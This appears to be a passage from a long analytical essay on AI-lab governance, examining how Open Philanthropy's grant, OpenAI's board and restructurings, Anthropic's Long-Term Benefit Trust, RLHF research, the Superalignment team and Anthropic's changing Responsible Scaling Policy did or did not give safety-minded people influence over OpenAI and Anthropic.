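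There is little evidence that Open Philanthropy's influence led to concrete changes at OpenAI. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that he was unsure what he could share for legal reasons, and that it is hard to establish what any one director changes. The best candidate is OpenAI's Charter of April 2018, in which the company said it expected to publish less because of safety concerns. This brought OpenAI closer to the view of Open Philanthropy, which had disagreed with its early enthusiasm for sharing AI widely. However, Sutskever had written in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open over time, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2017 that OpenAI had already moved away from its launch position.

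Some defenders of the grant credit it with OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to spend 20% of its computing power on alignment over four years. One critic replied that the pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. If the total grew 4.2-fold a year, as the computing power of the largest training runs had, the pledged amount would be 0.06% of the total by 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work less than a year after the pledge.

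Agreement between the leaders of Open Philanthropy and OpenAI weakened within months. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars, so Open Philanthropy bought its board seat just as OpenAI's leaders were concluding that a nonprofit structure would be inadequate.

In September 2017 Zilis relayed to Musk Altman's account that Karnofsky "was irked by the move to for-profit", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Karnofsky had apparently offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but had not firmly committed to it, and Altman had suggested $100 million. That would have covered about two years of spending at OpenAI's 2018 rate, but was far short of the billions the founders thought they needed. No such grant followed. Karnofsky was still a director when OpenAI created its for-profit company in March 2019.

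Open Philanthropy made no second grant to OpenAI. If it carried out the full review it had planned for the end of the three years, it did not publish it. Karnofsky defended the original grant on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2023. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but he thought it highly debatable that OpenAI had been bad for the world, and he guessed that another company in its place would have cared less about the risks. He added that the grant was largely about being part of OpenAI's early decisions. A garbled sentence in the transcript makes his overall verdict on the grant uncertain, but he clearly did not disown it.

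### The critics of 2017

Ben Hoffman attacked the grant within weeks, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that if OpenAI's research was a step towards superintelligence, OpenAI made a race with DeepMind more likely. He thought it more probable that the research was not such a step, in which case the grant drew money, talent and attention away from groups working directly on the long-run problem. The $30 million was more than the foundation's recent grants to four other AI safety organisations combined. Open Philanthropy did not claim that OpenAI was short of money, so Hoffman saw the grant as a bet on Karnofsky's personal influence, one that would also use up a good part of the time Karnofsky had for AI safety.

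One commenter replied that the influence was already working, since safety-minded staff and Karnofsky's board seat had reduced the "Open" in OpenAI to little more than a name. Hoffman found this worrying because OpenAI was still telling the public something else. He thought "winks by insiders are of limited value" compared with institutional incentives and public commitments.

Christiano, who worked at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, conceded that the lab was not yet investing much in alignment and that adding a group generally makes coordination harder. But he thought a sufficiently well-intentioned newcomer was nearly as likely to help. He asked whether Hoffman, if he were in Musk's place and believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to act destructively, would leave AI to them and hope for the best. Christiano did not share the fear that had led Musk to found OpenAI, and called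 the prospect of anyone monopolising AI development "extremely remote".

Other defenders argued that only a leading lab could make the field's researchers take safety seriously. They thought the researchers who eventually build AGI would listen to colleagues who had made real advances, but not to a small institute devoted to theory. Hoffman answered that those researchers also had to do the safety work, and that a lab with a safety brand might mostly spread a watered-down version of it.

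Sarah Constantin, another commenter, objected that the foundation had made its largest grant ever to an organisation that employed two of Karnofsky's friends and housemates, which looked like nepotism from outside. Open Philanthropy had disclosed the ties itself. Dario Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. The foundation had also relied heavily on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its criteria. Commenters pointed out that Google Brain and Facebook's lab had similar ambitions and similar talent.

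Constantin did not object to friends suggesting a grant, but she wanted some impersonal test before the foundation made it. She also saw a deeper problem with paying for influence. Any improvement in the organisation happens in private, so the funder can't justify the grant to outsiders as it could a grant to the most effective organisation.

Hoffman's suspicion that OpenAI's research would lead nowhere near superintelligence has not held up. Constantin's objection has proved the strongest, because nine years later no outsider can say what Karnofsky's board seat changed between 2017 and 2021. His personal ties also led him to leave the board in 2021. He cited a potential conflict of interest after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped start Anthropic.

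### The Charter and the profit cap

Most companies have no counterpart to OpenAI's Charter. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to AGI first. The company would settle the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

The OpenAI Charter promises that if a careful rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it instead. This addressed critics' fear of a race, but OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful enough, and the Charter gives outsiders no way to enforce the promise. The promise also assumes a single front-runner. In late 2026 three labs were close together, and if the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 was right, several of them, including OpenAI, might at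 once meet the Charter's suggested condition of a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept competing for customers and staff throughout.

OpenAI's 2019 restructuring limited investors' returns. Anything the new company earned above those limits would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

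The cap was meant for an extreme case, in which AGI earned more than any company ever had. One of the first investors, whose returns were capped at 100 times the investment, could still turn $10 million into $1 billion, so the cap did not weaken the ordinary motive to grow. It was also easier to change than it looked. The Economist reported in 2023 that the limits would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold limit would exceed 600-fold within ten years.

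### The dismissal of Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and had joined the board a few months after Karnofsky left. The other two were Altman and Brockman, who chaired the board. By 2023 Altman was both chief executive and a director, although in 2015 he had wanted to keep those roles separate.

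OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company, a majority of its board could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote. The board used this legal power to dismiss Altman, but he returned four days later. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed with two new directors.

The board's authority extended to the company's decisions but not to what the company depended on. Nearly everything OpenAI needed belonged to people who did not have to obey the board:

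- Its researchers could resign at any time. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to do so unless the directors stepped down.
- Its computers were Microsoft's. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and had rights to use OpenAI's models, and it offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them.
- Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive a collapse.

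The directors also explained very little. Sutskever had compiled a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct, but the board did not publish it, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. When Sutskever changed his mind and signed the employees' letter, the other three directors still had a majority. They could have refused to resign and kept control of a company with almost no staff. Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company fail could be consistent with its mission, but she and McCauley left after negotiating a new board and an investigation into the events.

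In 2017, Musk told his colleagues that they could protect themselves against him by threatening to leave. That threat later proved more powerful than the board, when employees used it to bring back a chief executive the board had dismissed.

*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an investigation into the OpenAI board's 2023 firing of Sam Altman found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The firing still bears on whether directors can enforce safety, because a board that cannot rely on what the chief executive tells it cannot oversee safety. Some people disagree, since safety was not the stated cause. Helen Toner, a former director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

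Critics of the 2017 grant cite Altman's return four days after the board fired him as proof that the board seat was worthless. One defender replied on a forum that prediction markets had thought Altman might well stay gone, so nobody could have known that the board would fail. That is a fair answer about 2017, when OpenAI had no investors and employees had no shares to sell, but it is less convincing about 2019, when Microsoft's money and employees' stakes created the interests that later defeated the board. Another commenter thought the mistake was failing to fight harder to keep the seats. By this commenter's count, people concerned about AI safety held about half of the board at the start of 2023 and none of it a year later.

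### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation and holds 26% of its shares, worth about $220 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation. Investors exchanged stakes with capped returns for ordinary shares with no cap.

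The nonprofit's 26% of the shares would bring it more than the old caps on investors' returns if OpenAI's outcome is good but not extreme, and much less in the extreme outcome the caps were designed for. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps on all investors together came to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps but would receive $2.6 trillion with its shares. If OpenAI paid out only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps but would now receive $260 billion.

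The foundation kept more control than OpenAI had first proposed. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement with California's attorney general lets the foundation appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

The power to hold back a model may be useful even to a board that could already dismiss the chief executive in 2023. Using it is a smaller step than removing a popular leader, and employees are less likely to resign over it. An attorney general can also enforce an agreement with the state, whereas nobody could enforce the Charter. However, Altman or someone he designates still makes the first decision on whether a model is safe to release, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law,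 told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Christiano are partly shielded from this conflict because they sit only on the foundation's board. Christiano joined it in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Nine years after he answered Hoffman as an employee, he holds a position much like the one Open Philanthropy bought for Karnofsky, and his is backed by a formal power to stop a release.

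The agreement may not last. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure kept OpenAI from getting a good price when it went public, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify it.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic started with a familiar arrangement, in which concerned investors held stakes and Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on its board until 2024. In September 2023, two months before OpenAI's crisis, it announced a more ambitious arrangement. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five people with no financial interest in the company who would choose a growing share of its directors and eventually a majority.

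The trustees were to choose one of five directors at first, then two and then three as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust is a "purpose trust", which the trustees must manage for a stated aim rather than for named beneficiaries, so no beneficiary can press them for money. They also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. According to loops's *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the notice gives the trust time to act through its directors.

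Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted that the trust gained its board majority on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. It lost that majority less than seven weeks later, when Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive has the deciding vote in a tie. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but it had not done so when loops described the board on 7 October.

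Later that month, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock, which separate voting rights from financial stakes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and founders for their own holdings | Up to 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
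| F | One share, held by a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including the directors the trust does not choose | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | One share, held by the trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |

Together, the founders and the trust choose the whole board. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders, who have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, can do so without losing any votes. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. They lose that share once there have been fewer than three founders at the company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*,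 directors would from then on serve staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer could not replace them all at once.

This arrangement is stronger than Altman's 2015 proposal for five people to decide how to use AGI. It divides power between two groups, names the people in each and sets rules for what happens when they leave. No single founder controls it. But the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. It has to act through the directors it chooses.

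If the directors chosen by the trust thought a new model was too dangerous to release and Dario Amodei disagreed, they could outvote the others four to three on a full board of seven. The founders could not remove them, because only the trust can. To that extent, the trust is in the same position as OpenAI's board in November 2023, with the legal authority to act.

But there are ways around the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the watchdog project AI Lab Watch, objected early on that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not published the terms for doing so. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override it, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement,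 which was still private in early October. After reading the public filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees sided with them.

OpenAI's employees had to threaten to wreck the company to reverse the board's decision, whereas Anthropic's employees could reverse one by voting with the founders. This is a reasonable protection against five foolish or captured trustees, but it also makes the trust weakest when the founders and staff agree, which is when an outside check would matter most.

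Much depends on who the trustees are. In October 2026 the four in office were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Trustees choose their own successors. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also found no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

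When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the trust had never publicly opposed the company's management. Amodei announced a six-week pretraining delay on 30 November, but he presented it as the company's own decision, so it is not an example of the trust opposing management. Nobody yet knows whether trustees would hold out against a chief executive who wanted to go ahead with training, or whether staff with valuable shares would back them.

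The founders' share protects Anthropic from public investors but not from its suppliers. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, but its offer of jobs and computers did much to bring Altman back. Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes at Anthropic, but by Mowshowitz's count the company has committed to about $800 billion of computing, which it would still owe if the trust's directors held back a model.

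## Safety-minded staff as a means of influence

Many early supporters of AI labs hoped for more from the staff than from the board, because employees shape a lab's work every day while directors and trustees can only rarely overrule its managers. These supporters believed that safety-minded employees could change a lab by doing research it would otherwise neglect, setting norms that colleagues and rivals would copy, refusing work they thought dangerous, or leaving.

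The belief that safety-minded staff can influence a lab is easy to confirm if any safety work counts as success. A company that sells AI wants models that follow instructions and don't help criminals, so it would pay for some safety work even if nobody on its staff feared AGI. Showing that staff changed a lab's course is harder. The lab must have given up speed, money or a product because staff pressed it to, and ideally the change lasted after those people left.

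### Research on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the research that safety-minded staff can most plausibly point to, because they developed it and nearly the whole industry adopted it. It began as a joint project between OpenAI and DeepMind, at a time when Musk and others at OpenAI saw DeepMind as a threat. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught simulated robots and game-playing programs to do things that people can recognise but can't easily specify, such as a backflip. The method works like this:

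1. The program tries things, and people receive pairs of clips of its attempts, each one to two seconds long.
2. For each pair, a person picks the clip that looks closer to the goal.
3. A second neural network learns to score clips in a way that predicts these choices. If two clips score a and b, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), so a clip that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time.
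4. The program trains to earn high scores, and its new attempts supply new clips.

Contractors took three to five seconds over each comparison. Teaching the backflip took about an hour of human feedback, and across the tasks people had to judge less than 1% of what the program did. The paper gave two reasons for the work. One was the concern, which it traced partly to Bostrom, that AI systems would pursue goals different from ours. The other was that cheap human feedback would make reinforcement learning practical for many more tasks.

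Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they took no interest in how such training might fail. He wanted to build the simple version to study its failures and then fix them with methods in which AI helps people judge. He also thought researchers would learn more from building such systems than from arguing about them.

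Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which came out two and a half years apart. He knew of no other lab focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF, apart from Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. Christiano answered that ChatGPT took off because it was a conversational assistant that anybody could use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought training the model on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's alarming chatbot, as a test of Christiano's claim. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, though the evidence for this was a guess by Gwern, and Habryka considered the result commercially unviable.

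Christiano's wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is just over four days. Habryka thought ChatGPT alone had brought AGI forward by eight to 16 weeks and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies that RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

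How much Christiano's team sped up AI and how much it made AI safer both depend on how soon another company would have used RLHF anyway. The sooner that would have happened, the less credit and blame the team deserves, which is awkward for both sides. Habryka complained that defenders of the research had told him both that it probably wouldn't happen without them and that it wouldn't remove a commercial bottleneck.

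An early start could have been valuable if it had helped researchers reach harder problems sooner. Christiano conceded that this mostly didn't happen at first. The more advanced methods needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF. He also thought critics had a stronger case against safety-minded people helping to train language models at all.

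RLHF changed how labs train their models, and few ideas from safety research have spread as far. But OpenAI gave up nothing it wanted to keep by adopting RLHF, so the adoption is poor evidence that safety researchers could have persuaded the company to accept a loss.

### GPT-2 and the departures of 2020

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 came closer to a sacrifice. In February 2019 the company announced the model but published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, helped lead this approach.

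The delay was an attempt to set a norm, since GPT-2 was hardly dangerous by later standards. It cost OpenAI little, because the company had no product to sell, and it couldn't stop others from building the model. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the largest version, using OpenAI's published description and about $50,000 of computing. In 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 instead of publishing the model. From then on, OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to keep its models private, so outsiders could no longer tell whether the norm was having any effect.

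Dario Amodei, who had argued for building GPT-3 quickly but holding it back, reportedly felt that Altman had misled him about its release. According to Hao, Amodei and several colleagues concluded that Altman had settled both the Microsoft deal and the release in advance while letting objectors think they still had a say. Some of them took their concerns to individual directors. By then they had tried research, internal argument and an appeal to the board.

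They left OpenAI in late 2020, and many of the employees who stayed took it as a rebuke of Altman, Daily Sabah reported. They had other reasons besides safety. By Hao's account, Amodei also wanted to control how AI was developed, and the group thought it had to hurry ("we're on a clock", one of them told her) because the scaling laws meant that training a leading model would keep getting more expensive.

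OpenAI continued its safety research. Christiano had run the team working on human feedback, and when he left in early 2021 to work on theory, Jan Leike took over. But OpenAI had lost several senior people who could argue with Altman as equals. Afterwards, the departures affected OpenAI mainly by creating a competitor whose rumoured chatbot hurried the release of ChatGPT. The people who left also lost much of the goodwill they had at OpenAI. While Altman was briefly out of his job in November 2023, OpenAI's directors spoke to Amodei about merging the two labs with him in charge. The news infuriated many OpenAI employees, and Reuters found that the anger persisted after Altman's return.

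### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, 20% of the computing power it had secured. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The pledge is an unusually good test of staff influence because it specified an amount of a resource that every other team also wanted.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never came close to providing the promised 20% and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the share, which could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it at the end. On the last reading, OpenAI might not yet have broken its promise when the team collapsed, but the team's leaders evidently did not expect to receive a large share later.

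Sutskever and Leike resigned on 14 May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic two weeks later. Sutskever founded his own company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, had left in April because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI.

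These resignations may have had more effect than the promise. On 28 May OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt a model's release. Altman was a member at first but left that September, when Kolter became chair. OpenAI was also under pressure from journalists and legislators that month, so the changes can't be attributed to the resignations alone.

Testimony from the 2026 trial suggests that a safety process can do little if managers are willing to go around it. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. According to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified that Altman had once told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip this review. When lawyers asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". She also agreed that he had undermined her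 and set executives against one another.

Murati now runs a competing company, and the jury did not have to decide whether her account was true. But she gave it under oath, and few people at OpenAI were better placed to know. If the chief technology officer couldn't rely on what the chief executive told her about the review, an ordinary engineer would have had little chance of noticing that someone had bypassed the review.

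### Anthropic's case for an example at the frontier

Anthropic's founders concluded that safety-minded people needed their own lab. Amodei recalled in November 2026 that he had started out as a biologist and joined the AI field in 2014, hoping it would speed up medical research, and that by 2016 he was also working on its risks. He wanted Anthropic to start a "race to the top", which depended on rivals having to match its standards. He told TIME that he wanted an industry in which "everyone can be the good guy".

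An early test was Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022. The company may have given up an early lead in chatbots, so the decision counts as a real sacrifice, but it did not lead rivals to adopt better practices, since the public did not know about it at the time. In March 2023 Anthropic explained that it had started to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By this reasoning, a lab can avoid starting a race but has no reason to keep waiting once its rivals have released something as good.

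The better test is the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and matched them to what models could do. If a model could help someone with basic training make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft in place, or pause.

OpenAI followed with a similar framework within three months and Google DeepMind within eight. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Six set conditions for halting both development and deployment, three for halting deployment only, and two for halting development only. Cohere set no conditions for halting either.

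Anthropic was the first company to adopt such a policy, but it cannot take all the credit, because METR had introduced the idea in 2023 with help from Karnofsky. The British government asked leading companies for such policies before its AI safety summit that November, and 16 companies promised to publish them at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. But governments found it easier to ask for something that one company had already done. The strongest evidence that Anthropic's example worked is that California, New York and the European Union have since written versions of these policies into their rules, so the practice no longer depends on who works at the labs.

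The frameworks are weak, though. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found the commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or to show whether it had kept them. The median score was about 18%, and a company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 54%.

### How the scaling policy changed

Anthropic loosened the policy early on, then rewrote it and later made some repairs, according to its public log of the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026) and other accounts of the changes.

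| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready; exception only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Pause kept; wider exception if a rival lacks equivalent safeguards; tests every six months, not three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
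| 3.0 | February 2026 | Pause dropped; published safety goals and regular risk reports added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Anthropic's trust may request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

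The timing of some changes matters as much as their content. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model. It had promised in the first version of the policy to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, but it did not. On 10 February 2026 it judged that its newest model could not yet automate the work of a junior researcher, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

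Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons when it released version 3.0. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, stronger models were available. The US government had also become more interested in competition than in safety. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that Anthropic told Business Insider it had dropped the pause because of "heightened competition" and weak regulation.

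Karnofsky, who had once hoped to influence OpenAI from its board, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in which he spoke only for himself, he wrote that the old policy had made Anthropic much better at stopping people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That took work from teams with different managers and priorities, and he doubted they would have done it without something like the policy. He was less sure that the result was worth all the effort. He thought the policy's effect on security was mixed, because the focus on preventing theft of the models may have drawn attention from duller basic precautions.

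He considered the next levels unworkable. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect them from state-backed hackers in that time without a pause, perhaps of several years, or restrictions with much the same effect. He did not think Anthropic should slow down alone, and wrote that getting responsible companies to do so had never been a goal of such policies.

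Many people had understood the policy differently. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as depending on what other companies did, and that the policy's text presented it as unconditional. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. The 2024 announcement *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* supports their reading, because it stressed that Anthropic was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky accepted that it had been easy to get the wrong impression and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

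*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis by Williams and Freund, found that the company used to promise strong safeguards but allow itself to weaken them if rivals lagged. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic would pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

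This is a serious problem for the founders' original case. An example can raise standards only if some lab sets it, and none will if each waits for its rivals to adopt stronger safeguards first. Anthropic still goes first in some respects. It kept its ASL-3 safeguards regardless of what others do, began publishing risk reports, and later delayed a training run when no rule required it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met one of its new goals almost three months early, by building an automated system to find weaknesses in its defences against biological weapons. But Anthropic itself set that goal and judged that it had been met.

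So the staff who wrote the policy changed what Anthropic did, at some burden to the company. The policy's most burdensome promise lasted about two and a half years, and Anthropic withdrew it when the company expected to have to act on it soon.

### Whether the founders were accelerationists

One critic concludes that Anthropic's founders acted from the start as "moderate accelerationists" who sped up AI while giving safety as the reason. Four of the seven founders had worked on the scaling laws paper. By April 2023 the company was telling investors that it would spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than any then available. It offered features that ChatGPT lacked, including an early program, released in October 2024, that could operate a computer by itself. A month later it joined Amazon and the data company Palantir to supply Claude to US defence and intelligence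 agencies. The critic grants that Anthropic was less reckless than OpenAI but still considers it reckless.

The critic also argues that Anthropic weakened outside control. In 2024 it opposed the first version of SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state sue AI companies over inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic wanted the state to penalise companies only after a catastrophe, arguing that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It gave the bill lukewarm support only after the legislature amended it, and the governor then vetoed it. Anthropic's defenders can answer that it endorsed SB 53, the transparency law California passed in 2025, and that Amodei now wants a law requiring waiting periods for new models. Anthropic has moved towards regulation, but in 2024 it helped to weaken a bill that other people in AI safety were trying to pass.

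Another reply, from a defender of working at the labs, was that if people who worry about AI refused to work on leading models, they would leave the field to companies that don't worry about it. The defender thought it fair to say that Anthropic's leaders had brought AGI significantly closer, but argued that one more employee hardly changes when it arrives and could do much more to reduce the risk. The argument works for an engineer deciding whether to take a job, but not for the founders, who decided to create the company, or for an adviser who sends hundreds of engineers to the labs.

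Hao's criticism is harder to answer because it is about what Anthropic became. She found that it differed from OpenAI more in style than in substance, pursuing scale and growing secretive as OpenAI had. That judgment was too harsh for 2022 and the early scaling policy, when Anthropic made sacrifices that OpenAI did not. It is harder to dispute for the years when both companies were racing to sell coding tools and go public.

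### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers that do the most good, directed people to the labs. In 2018 it interviewed Daniel Ziegler on its podcast. He had left a doctorate at Stanford to join OpenAI's safety team, and would be first author of its 2019 paper on applying human feedback to language models. His career was the kind 80,000 Hours had in mind, in which a talented engineer joins a lab to do safety research.

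By 2023, 80,000 Hours was giving more guarded advice. Its career review *Should you work at a leading AI lab* called such work an important option that could reduce the risk of catastrophe, build valuable skills and give people a chance to shape how a lab governed itself. It also warned that some jobs could do substantial harm and that people should probably avoid certain roles. The harmful jobs were hard to tell from the helpful ones, since the same work can make a model both safer and easier to sell.

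After the resignations at OpenAI in 2024, some people in AI safety asked 80,000 Hours to remove the company from its job board. 80,000 Hours kept listing OpenAI jobs that it considered relevant to safety or security. One critic flagged several other listings, and 80,000 Hours removed one, for a software engineer on a "Human Data" team, because the job now looked more focused on capabilities than when it was first advertised. Such teams typically collect the comparisons that RLHF depends on, so even a specialist organisation could not easily classify work that safety researchers had started in 2017 as safety or capabilities. The critic also pointed out that the board described its jobs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, and that most readers knew little about the case against working at a lab.

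In April 2025, 80,000 Hours made AGI its main focus. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) said that most of the very best ways to have an impact through a career now came from helping AGI go well. Shorter timelines made advice on AI more urgent but left new recruits less time to rise to positions of influence. An opposing post, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, argued that no lab had a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people and that one more researcher would not change the odds much, even one who resisted the company's incentives. A researcher who found something important might have signed an agreement not to take it elsewhere.

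The organisation changed its view of which lab jobs were good more than its view that labs were a good place to work. That was reasonable if safety teams could get results, but it needed evidence that safety staff had influence, not just that labs employed them. The clearest evidence available in 2024 came from the Superalignment team, which had a famous leader and a budget but could not get the chips it had been publicly promised.

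### Pay, equity and competition

Some of this was foreseeable. In June 2015 Altman proposed that researchers' pay should not depend on what they built, which suggests he saw how pay might distort their judgement. OpenAI publicly gave up that protection in 2019, when its new company let employees share in the profits. From then on, anyone choosing a job there could work out that delaying a product might make the staff poorer, including the safety staff.

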